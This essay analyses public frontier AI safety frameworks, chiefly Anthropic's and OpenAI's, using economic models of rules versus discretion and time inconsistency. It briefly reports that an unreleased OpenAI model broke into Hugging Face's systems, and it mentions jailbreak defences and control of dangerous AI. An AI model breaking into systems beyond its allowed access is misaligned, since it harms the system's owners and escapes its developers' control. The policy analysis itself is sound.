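# Rules versus discretion in public AI safety commitments, and the cost of revising them

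## What have AI developers promised in public?

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer explains how it will test its most capable ("frontier") models for severe risks and what it will do about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI deals with smaller harms by other means.

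METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first one that September. The early developers wrote theirs voluntarily, but laws in California and the EU now require the largest developers to publish something similar. Most disputes about these documents arise because the same company usually writes the promise, judges whether it has kept it and decides when to change it.

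In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve provide for revisions. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

### An if-then commitment and its parts

Most of these documents are based on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". OpenAI's promise about cyberattacks is a useful example because it was put to use in 2026.

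OpenAI starts with a capability, in this case the ability to help build tools for computer attack and defence and to run such operations. It then defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of that ability at which the company's duties change. A model reaches Critical if, given tools, it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

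OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities. Some of the tests are automated so that staff can repeat them for each new model. These measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability rather than the ability itself, and the company occasionally does a deeper study to check that they can be trusted.

Once a model reaches the High level, OpenAI promises safeguards, meaning measures that reduce the risk from the model. These are security controls, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. At the Critical level, it promises safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

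For Critical cyber ability, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI had not yet written those standards in April 2025. Taken literally, the halt would end once OpenAI had specified the standards, even if it had not built or tested the safeguards. That is probably not the intended reading, because elsewhere in the same document OpenAI promises that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Still, the text is not precise enough to establish when work would have to stop or could start again.

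### The main documents

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had put measures in place to keep the risk acceptable, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its own framework. The framework tied limits on both release and development to a model's level of risk, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents.

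At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not. The twelve include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, as well as smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic.

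Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", the levels at which an unprotected model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Despite the name, these are closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical.

| Date | Developer | Document | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) 1.0 | First published framework |
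| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | Limits on release and development by risk level |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Promise to publish a framework |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | RSP 2.0 | New thresholds, less prescriptive testing |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | High and Critical thresholds in three areas |
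| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.2 | Narrower security standard |
| In force by December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.0 | Complete rewrite |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Written to meet California and EU law |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.4 | Fourth amendment since the rewrite |

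As of December 2026, Anthropic follows version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This version builds on a rewrite announced in February (Anthropic, 2026), which dropped the company's promise to keep to its strictest standards whatever its rivals did. Much of what the 2023 version covered with hard commitments is now in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which Anthropic grades itself. For instance, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company finished an in-house method for finding ways around its weapons filters, nearly three months ahead of its target date.

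OpenAI has two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it wrote for regulators. When it published the second in May, it described the first as still the foundation of its approach. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. By then OpenAI had found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical cyber threshold, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. At the end of September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework for its new training practices.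 The published Preparedness Framework is still Version 2, from April 2025.

Some of the newest promises are in none of these documents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described steps the company had taken voluntarily and alone, which he hoped to formalise over time. One was to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

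### Rules and discretion

A rule fixes a course of action in advance and leaves little to judgment when the time comes. Discretion is the freedom to choose whatever action looks best at the time. Anthropic's original promise to test its models every three months was close to a pure rule, because anyone who knew the test dates could check whether the company had kept it. Its decision in November 2026 to hold back new models was closer to discretion. Discretion can be stricter than a rule in practice, and Anthropic has stated in its policy since April that it may pause even when the policy does not require it.

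Real frameworks mix rules and discretion, usually by fixing a threshold in words and leaving people to judge whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers but still takes a lot of judgment to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation.

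Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the total would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

Applying this threshold takes judgment, even though it reads like a rule. Someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and decide whether automation is a plausible cause of the difference. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, before either change, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting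 harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also acknowledges using discretion, describing a finding that a model has reached a threshold as partly "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company has sometimes leaned towards caution, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

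Developers also use judgment to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and everyone involved works for the developer or sits on its board. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in ordinary cases.

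Anthropic's substantive commitments have become more discretionary over time. In 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to make the case that a model is well short of a threshold, arguing that fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms. By 2026 it considered fixed lists of future controls "overly rigid". Over the same period it added procedural rules. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. If it justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, meaning that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Outsiders can check compliance with most of these rules more easily than they can judge whether a safeguard is strong enough,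 but the rules constrain what the company does with its models much less than safeguard requirements do.

### What a developer can do when a promise becomes inconvenient

Sooner or later, a promise of this kind conflicts with a release, a training run or a deadline. The developer then has four options, which readers can tell apart by checking what the version of the promise in force that day allowed.

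- It can keep the promise. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reported that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra and was pausing work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls.
- It can invoke an escape clause, a provision written in advance that allows departure from a rule under stated conditions. Hypothetically, a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, and OpenAI cites the clause on competitors in its 2025 framework to relax its own requirements.
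- It can revise the document. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders.
- It can breach the promise. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit.

The breach in that last example was tiny, and Anthropic judged that it had posed minimal risk. In the same update, the company lengthened the interval to six months, which made the same lapse permissible in future. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

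Revision is also the hardest of the four to police. An escape clause states its conditions in advance, so outsiders can check whether they hold, whereas a provision for updates usually specifies only a procedure. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date". The public may therefore learn of a weaker promise on the day it takes effect. OpenAI's Astra pause is also an imperfect case, since the company had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate standards, but it announced a pause on part of the work, together with new controls.

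Anthropic's account of its own safety policy has evidence both for and against binding public commitments. The company credits the policy with acting as a "forcing function", a deadline that got difficult safety work done despite competing commercial priorities. It also found that the three-month schedule pushed its teams to test often when they should have been testing better. Economists have debated the choice between rules and discretion for half a century, mostly with central banks in mind. If a company can drop a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient, its rivals, its staff and governments have little reason to rely on it, but if it can't, it may have to keep following a threshold or a test that its own researchers no longer believe in.

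## Why would a developer go back on a promise it meant?

A company may drop a promise it meant to keep, even if nothing unexpected has happened, because the plan that was best to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out. Economists call this time inconsistency. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed how easily governments run into this problem, and the committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics called it the paper's key insight.

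### Flood plains and patents

Suppose a government wants a flood plain to stay empty, but would pay for dams and levees if people already lived there. It announces that it will never build flood defences. People would build their houses elsewhere if they believed this, but they can work out that the government will protect the houses once they are standing. They build on the plain, and army engineers then build the dams. The government has made a sensible choice at each step and still ends up with houses it didn't want and a bill for protecting them. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

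Kydland and Prescott also use the example of patents. Before an invention exists, a government wants to promise inventors a period of monopoly so that they will do the work. Once it exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to withhold the protection. The patent example is closer to an AI developer's position than the flood plain example, because inventors who trust the promise hand over something valuable and can't take it back.

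The government in these examples has a fixed goal that everyone agrees on, knows what its actions will do, and considers the whole future when it decides. It still goes wrong because people act earlier, based on what they expect it to decide. By the time it decides, their choices are already made, so it ignores the effect its decision had on them.

The problem does not always arise. According to Kydland and Prescott, deciding case by case is as good as following the best plan if people's early choices don't depend on what they expect the policymaker to do later, or if those choices don't affect the result. Both conditions matter for AI developers.

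### The central bank's temptation

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the argument into a small model of a monetary authority, such as a central bank. Inflation does harm, and each additional point does more harm than the last. But surprise inflation has benefits, because it can lower unemployment and it reduces the real value of government debt. The United States had about $1 trillion of public debt in 1981, so one percentage point of surprise inflation would have reduced its real value by about $10 billion.

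With the benefit of surprise held constant, the bank's loss in a single period is

L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The number a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much a surprise helps. The bank wants L as low as possible, and a negative L is a gain.

Suppose first that the bank has discretion. It chooses π after people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. Raising inflation slightly adds harm at the rate aπ and brings a benefit at the rate b, so the bank raises it until the two are equal, at π = b/a. People understand the bank's incentives and expect exactly this, so there is no surprise and the second term is zero. The loss is then (a/2)(b/a)², or b²/(2a).

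Now suppose the bank can bind itself to a rule. People then expect the inflation the rule sets, so the second term is zero whichever rule the bank picks. The best rule is zero inflation, with a loss of zero.

If people believe the rule and the bank breaks it, expected inflation πᵉ is zero and the bank's best choice is again b/a. The harm is b²/2a and the benefit is b²/a, so the loss is −b²/2a, which is lower than the loss of zero under the rule. Barro and Gordon call the gain from breaking a believed rule the "temptation".

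For example, if a = 1 and b = 2, then b/a is 2% inflation. The table gives the bank's loss in each case.

| | Bank delivers 0% | Bank delivers 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 (rule kept) | −2 (cheating) |
| People expect 2% | 4 | 2 (discretion) |

In every row, 2% inflation gives the bank the lower loss. People can see this, so they expect 2%, and the bank ends up with inflation, no surprise, and a loss of 2. A bank that could not cheat would have had a loss of 0.

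### The same sum for an AI developer

Suppose a developer promises to have a costly safeguard in place before continuing work on a model that reaches a certain capability threshold. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that being trusted is worth 10 to the developer. When the threshold arrives, putting the safeguard in place costs it 6, and skipping the safeguard costs it 2, perhaps through a higher risk of an accident it would have to pay for. Others decide whether to trust the developer before they see which it does.

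| | Developer keeps the promise | Developer skips the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Others trusted it | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Others foresaw the skipping | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

When the threshold is reached, the developer either already has the 10 or will never get it. It can now only choose between losing 6 by keeping its promise and losing 2 by skipping what it promised, so skipping is better by 4 in both rows. Anyone who can work this out in advance will not trust the developer, which then ends up with −2.

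A developer that had bound itself to the plan would have had 4. The difference is 6, which is the most it should be willing to give up for a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes or prevents later departures from the plan. So the promise can be sincere, because on the day it signs, the developer wants to be a company that keeps it. Barro and Gordon later showed that when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, fear of losing trust can partly replace a binding rule.

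The analogy with the monetary model leaves out the developer's effect on other people. In that model, the bank wants what the ordinary person wants, and both would like the bank to be bound. The developer's calculation includes only its own gains and losses. If skipping the safeguard also caused a loss of 50 to everyone else, the public would want the safeguard even if nobody had ever promised it. That is a reason for regulation even if developers always keep their promises.

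### Whose trust is it?

In the example, the 10 has to come from people who act differently because they believe the promise, most likely staff, regulators, rivals and customers.

Staff give a developer years of work, and often their reputation among people who worry about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects complaints from some of these people after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Oliver Habryka, one of them, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In his view, the employees gained a "social license" to work there. It is less clear how many people relied on the promise. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) defends the rewrite, which he led at Anthropic. When a commenter objected that people had made career decisions based on the old promise, Karnofsky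 replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it.

Regulators can give developers time by holding off on stricter laws while voluntary promises seem to be working, but they may get little in return. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on a set of voluntary promises to the US government that dates from 2023. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, so a government that trusted all sixteen equally would have been badly wrong about some of them.

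A rival can offer its own restraint in return for a developer's. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and it points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But publishing a similar document is much less expensive than holding back a model, and a company would need to be confident in a competitor's promise to hold back before doing the same.

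Customers give developers contracts, and investors give them money. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, suggest that businesses building on a model could use assessments of safety frameworks to see what risks they might inherit, and that investors could use them to judge their exposure. It is hard to say how many buyers choose a model on those grounds.

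### What if nobody acts on the promise?

If the promise changes nobody's behaviour, the 10 in the example becomes 0. Keeping the promise then gives −6 and skipping gives −2, so a developer that bound itself would be 4 worse off. With these numbers, binding is worthwhile only if trust is worth more than 4.

The comparison with central banks is weakest here. Anyone who signs a wage contract or lends money has to form some expectation of future inflation, and that expectation affects the economy whether or not they have heard of the central bank's target. But an engineer may join a developer for the work and the pay, and a customer may buy the best model, without reading the developer's frontier safety framework or forming a view of it.

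Some of those who did read Anthropic's policy never believed the part about pausing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, were less worried than others about losing the pause commitment, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. With readers like these, the classical gain from commitment was small from the start.

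The promise still has an effect inside the company. According to Karnofsky, this was one of the main aims in 2023, and it never required ironclad commitments, because the company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly tied to safety. His best example is Anthropic's defence against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to give forbidden help, in this case with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had to fit filters into the systems that serve customers, keep running costs low, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests and get partner companies to use the filters too. People in many departments had to put this ahead of their own priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have got as far without the policy, although he isn't sure the result was worth the effort. His testimony carries some weight because he was arguing for loosening the policy.

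But the internal effect also depends on credibility. An engineer with other priorities has a strong reason to finish a safeguard if the launch can't happen without it, and a much weaker one if everyone expects a waiver. Mowshowitz raised this worry about the 2026 rewrite, which removed the requirement to stop. Karnofsky calls it an open question whether the new public goals will push the company as hard as the old requirements did, though he is fairly optimistic.

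### Temptation, new information and changed circumstances

Time inconsistency is only one reason a developer might go back on a promise. In that case, as in the example, the developer is tempted to break the promise even though everything has turned out as expected. A developer may also have learned something that makes the promise look like a mistake, or its circumstances may have changed, most obviously because of what its rivals do.

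One way to separate these reasons is to ask whether the developer, knowing what it knows now, would still want to have bound itself at the start. If so, the reason is temptation. The developer in the example would, because being trusted and bound gives it 4 and being distrusted gives it −2.

Now suppose new information shows the developer that the safeguard costs 13 instead of 6. Being trusted and keeping the promise gives 10 − 13 = −3, which is worse than −2, so even a developer able to bind itself would have been better off without the promise. Anthropic gave new information as a reason for its 2026 rewrite. It had expected its capability thresholds to show clearly when a model had become dangerous. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong case that the risk was low, and the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial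 was also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Changed circumstances can have the same effect. If rivals release similar models without safeguards and buyers stop caring, trust might be worth 3 instead of 10, and keeping the promise would give 3 − 6 = −3. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models changing circumstances more carefully. Two firms choose at each moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause as long as their capabilities are not too far above what safety can handle, and both race once the gap is larger. The state of the race would therefore determine whether a firm in this model kept a promise to pause whenever AI outran safety. It would keep the promise when the gap was small and break it when the gap was large.

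Still, "our rivals didn't follow" is a weaker excuse than "we learned something", because it was foreseeable. Kydland and Prescott note that a plan can deal with uncertainty by setting out in advance how to respond to whatever happens. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* likewise describes rules that prescribe the same action in all circumstances and rules that prescribe different actions for different circumstances. An if-then commitment already makes a developer's actions depend on a model's abilities, and it could make them depend on rivals' behaviour as well. By October 2026 Anthropic seems to have come close to saying openly that its own actions would depend on its rivals'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing for a public share sale as meaning that it would slow the frontier only if the rest of the industry did too. A company that makes this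 clear from the beginning breaks no promise when it goes ahead alongside everyone else.

A developer's reason for going back on a promise matters because guarding against temptation calls for tighter commitments, while responding to new information or changed circumstances calls for room to revise them.

Outsiders can rarely tell which reason is at work. Even sympathetic accounts of Anthropic's February rewrite, for example, differ. Karnofsky says it was "first and foremost" a matter of learning from design flaws, and adds that the poor prospects for government action were not a recent discovery. Williams and Freund say the main justification is a collective action problem, in which a careful company that slows down alone falls behind careless ones. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people relied on, though he prefers an open admission to a quiet breach later. These accounts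 are compatible. A company tempted to break a promise also has a motive to talk about what it has learned, and its staff may well believe what they say.

OpenAI's pledge of computing power is just as hard to classify. The company publicly committed 20% of its computing resources to controlling the most dangerous kind of AI. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team doing this work never received those resources, according to people familiar with the team. This looks like temptation, since the company could use the same computers for its products, but a reader of the news could not have ruled out a change of research plans.

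Written explanations of changes would help a little. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Few of the promises were firm to begin with. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

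### Is it better to promise early?

If developers are so tempted to go back on a promise when the threshold arrives, the best time to get one may be long before. The best-known case for this is Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's first policy, was writing when many people were calling for an immediate pause in AI development. He argued that they should ask instead for responsible scaling policies, which are published conditions under which a developer would stop and later resume. He reasoned that the strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and that companies and governments give up possible future value much more readily than value they already have. People who doubted that AI would ever become dangerous could agree too, because they would expect the conditions never to be met.

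In a hypothetical case, a pause would cost a developer 100, and a promise to pause would earn it 30 in trust. The developer would refuse to pause today because the cost exceeds the gain. But if it thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of ever reaching the threshold that triggers the pause, the expected cost of promising is 25, which is less than 30, so it makes the promise.

The objection is that a developer can easily drop a promise that was easy to make early. If the threshold is reached, the developer loses 100 by keeping the promise, and it received its 30 long ago. Signing is also weak evidence of its intentions, since a company that plans to break the promise gains the same 30 and expects to lose much less. A developer that thinks the threshold is very unlikely to be reached expects to lose the least by signing, and it is also the least likely to have prepared.

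And the threshold may be close. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. This was about two years after the first framework appeared.

An early promise can survive this if, before it falls due, something makes it hard to break. Hubinger's answer was that governments would turn the voluntary commitments into law once most companies had signed. Whether they have done so is disputed. Anthropic counts the laws that now require developers to publish frameworks as a success for its policy. Karnofsky doesn't think regulators have come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses. A commenter replied that, under the EU's Code of Practice, companies are already supposed to proceed only if they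 have found the risks acceptable, although each company initially makes that finding itself.

In a later comment under *RSPs are pauses done right*, a reader concluded that purely voluntary policies were unlikely to make a company pause on its own until it reached a reasonable level of safety, and that the title would be roughly right only for policies backed by regulation. Hubinger replied that his plan had always included a role for government. By 2026 he was saying that people should put less weight on the plan, because the policies had become extremely unlikely to be turned into law.

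*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) defines discretion as a rule that "provides no guarantees about the government's future behavior". Critics of Anthropic's old policy make much the same complaint about a commitment that its author can rewrite at any time. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force the company to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on whether it would. Mowshowitz noted that by April 2026 the market probability was about zero. When Anthropic did hold back new models that November, it was making a new decision, nine months after deleting the promise.

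## When is a fixed rule worse than case-by-case judgment?

In Barro and Gordon's model, zero inflation is the best rule in every period, so a central bank loses nothing by committing to it. An AI developer can't be as sure what the right action will be. A safeguard that looks necessary when the company writes its frontier safety framework may prove pointless or far too weak two years later. A fixed rule can therefore do more harm than the temptation it guards against.

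### Uncertainty against bias

A simple mathematical model with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose one number measures the strength of a developer's safeguards, and s is the right level for a particular AI model. The loss is the square of the distance from s, so safeguards that are too strong by 3 and safeguards that are too weak by 3 both give a loss of 9.

When the developer writes its plan, it knows the average value of s and the variance σ² (the average squared distance from that average), but not s itself. If it has to fix the level in advance, its best choice is the average, and its expected loss is σ².

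The alternative is to leave the decision to someone who will know s when the time comes. This person tends to favour too few safeguards, because they cost money and delay the launch, and so chooses s − b. The loss is b² every time, so the fixed rule is better only if b² is larger than σ².

Suppose the right level is 7 or 13 with equal chance, and b = 2. A rule fixed at 10 misses by 3 in both cases, for a squared loss of 9. A person with discretion chooses 5 or 11 and misses by 2, for a squared loss of 4, so discretion is better.

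The developer can do better still by setting a floor of 7 and leaving the person free to choose any level above it. If the right level is 7, the person would prefer 5 but has to provide 7, so the loss is zero. If the right level is 13, the person chooses 11 and the loss is 4. The average loss is 2.

Now suppose the right level is 9 or 11. The loss is only 1 under the rule at 10, but still 4 under discretion. The best floor is now 10. The person would like to choose 7 or 9, both below the floor, so they choose 10 in either case, as the rule requires.

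| Right level | σ² | b² | Loss with a rule at 10 | Loss with discretion | Loss with the best floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 13 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 (floor of 7) |
| 9 or 11 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 (floor of 10) |

### When a minimum is the right rule

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, work out how generally this result holds. They consider a person who wants to save but expects to overspend once the money is at hand. The person also expects to learn something by then, such as how urgently the money is needed. Ruling out every later choice would prevent the overspending but waste this information, so the economists ask which options the person should rule out beforehand.

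When planning, a person values the outcome at θU(c) + W(k), where c is spending, k is savings and θ is the urgency of spending. When the time comes to spend, the person values it at θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1, so savings count for less than planned. With β = 0.5, someone with an urgency of 1 spends exactly as much as a disciplined person (β = 1) with an urgency of 2, so an observer who sees only the spending can't tell whether need or temptation caused it.

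At the extreme, however, an observer can tell that a choice is unjustified. If true urgency never exceeds 3, a person cannot justify spending as though it were 4, so flexibility to do so has no value. This is why the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings. In the safeguards example, wanting a level of 5 is also unjustified, because the right level is never below 7.

A minimum alone is the best plan only if the probability density of urgency doesn't fall too steeply as urgency rises. The limit depends on the temptation. With β = 0.5, the density may fall by up to about 3% for each 1% rise in urgency. With β = 0.9, where temptation is milder, it may fall by up to about 11%, so a minimum alone is more likely to be enough. Where the condition fails, the person can do better by also ruling out some options in the middle.

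Ruling out intermediate levels can work well. Suppose the developer in the first example may choose only 7 or 13. If 13 is right, the person deciding would prefer 11, but chooses 13 because it is closer to 11 than 7 is. If 7 is right, they choose 7, so the loss is zero in both cases. Safety levels that come in large steps, such as Anthropic's ASL-2 and ASL-3, may have some of this advantage, since nobody can lower them by a small amount. The advantage disappears when the possible right levels are too close together. If they are 9 and 11, and those are the only options, the person always chooses 9, for an average loss of 2, which is worse than the simple rule. Amador and colleagues also show that the zero-loss result no longer holds when urgency can take any value in a range.

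The best minimum rises as temptation grows. Amador and colleagues show that the same mathematics applies when the bias comes from ignoring the effects of one's choices on others, as when homeowners neglect what their neighbours have to look at. For an AI developer, then, b includes the harm to everyone else that the developer leaves out of its own calculation.

### Discretion with a limit

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reached a similar answer for central banks. Their bank faces the same temptation as Barro and Gordon's, but it also knows something about the state of the economy that the public doesn't. In their model, the best arrangement is a legal cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it. The cap limits the bank's bias towards too much inflation, just as a floor on safeguards limits a developer that leans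 towards too few. As the temptation grows relative to the importance of the bank's private knowledge, the best cap gets tighter, and in severe cases, such as the example with 9 and 11, the best amount of discretion is none.

An earlier version, by Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2004), includes a simple example that shows the link to b. The bank observes a shock θ, and the best inflation rate would be θ/2 if everyone could see the shock. A bank with full discretion tries to push unemployment below its natural rate U. People expect this, and inflation ends up at θ/2 + U. The bank therefore responds to the shock by the right amount but always adds the same excess, U, which corresponds to b.

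The most important of the economists' assumptions is that the decider knows more than outsiders do. Amador and colleagues point out that if outsiders could observe and verify the person's urgency, the person could write it into the plan and there would be no trade-off left. Athey and colleagues argue that a central bank without special knowledge should have no discretion, because society could work out the best policy as easily as the bank could. They make an exception for rare and strange events, where they say everybody accepts opt-out clauses.

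The papers also assume that the limit holds. The saver can't move the minimum when the money arrives, and the central bank can't rewrite the law on inflation. A developer that writes its own framework can usually change its limits. Another simplification is that each period brings a new shock that has no bearing on the next. What a company learns about a dangerous ability stays relevant for years, and Halac and Yared depart from the 2006 model for a similar reason, letting the shocks to a government persist. They too accept that a fiscal constitution can't spell out what to do in every contingency and that some discretion may be best.

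### Does the developer know enough to deserve discretion?

AI developers clearly know things that outsiders don't, because they can test models nobody else has seen. The case for discretion depends on how much they learn from those tests, which is less clear.

If the decider in the example with 7 and 13 knows nothing about the particular case, the best guess is 10 and the biased choice is 8. The loss is then 1 in half of cases and 25 in the other half. The average is 13, or σ² + b², because the decider is as uncertain as the rule's author was and is also biased.

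Suppose instead that tests point to the right answer three times out of four. If they point to 13, the best estimate is 11.5 and the decider chooses 9.5. If they point to 7, the best estimate is 8.5 and the decider chooses 6.5. The average loss is 10.75 either way, higher than the 9 from a rule that ignores the tests and the 4 from discretion with perfect tests. So when a developer asks for more discretion because testing is difficult, that difficulty is also a reason to give it less, since poor tests leave its staff with little private knowledge to act on.

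Discretion is also less useful if independent evaluators get the same access as staff, because a plan can then refer to what they find and the developer has less private knowledge to act on.

### Is it too early to plan for superintelligence?

Several companies hope to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. When critics ask for a detailed safety plan, a developer can reply that it is too early to write one, because nobody knows what such systems will be like or which safeguards will work on them.

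In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 but declined to define all the higher levels, because the definitions "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It compared the task to building an aeroplane while flying it. In the 2024 version, Anthropic wrote that it could not anticipate the right measures for models far beyond the frontier at the time.

In the small model's terms, the developer is claiming that σ² is large. This is a good argument against fixing the details, since a rule in the middle of a wide range will usually be far from the right answer, but it is a poor argument against a minimum. If the range in the example widens to 7 or 25, σ² rises from 9 to 81, and the best fixed rule, 16, now loses 81. Discretion still loses 4, and discretion with a floor of 7 still loses 2, so the floor reduces the loss by 2, exactly as before.

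Whether a floor does worse than discretion depends on the lowest level of safeguards that might turn out to be right. If the right level could be either 1 or 13, a floor of 7 would lose 20 on average, five times as much as full discretion. So a developer who objects to any minimum has to argue that a superintelligent system might need hardly any safeguards, not just that nobody knows which safeguards will work. A company can be very unsure how to make such a system do what people want and still be confident that thieves should not be able to copy it.

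Amador and colleagues describe how the best plan can leave complete freedom if there is no upper limit on how urgent spending might be and extreme urgency is common enough. The equivalent for AI would be a serious chance that almost no safeguards were needed, which is hard to believe of the most powerful systems anyone has built.

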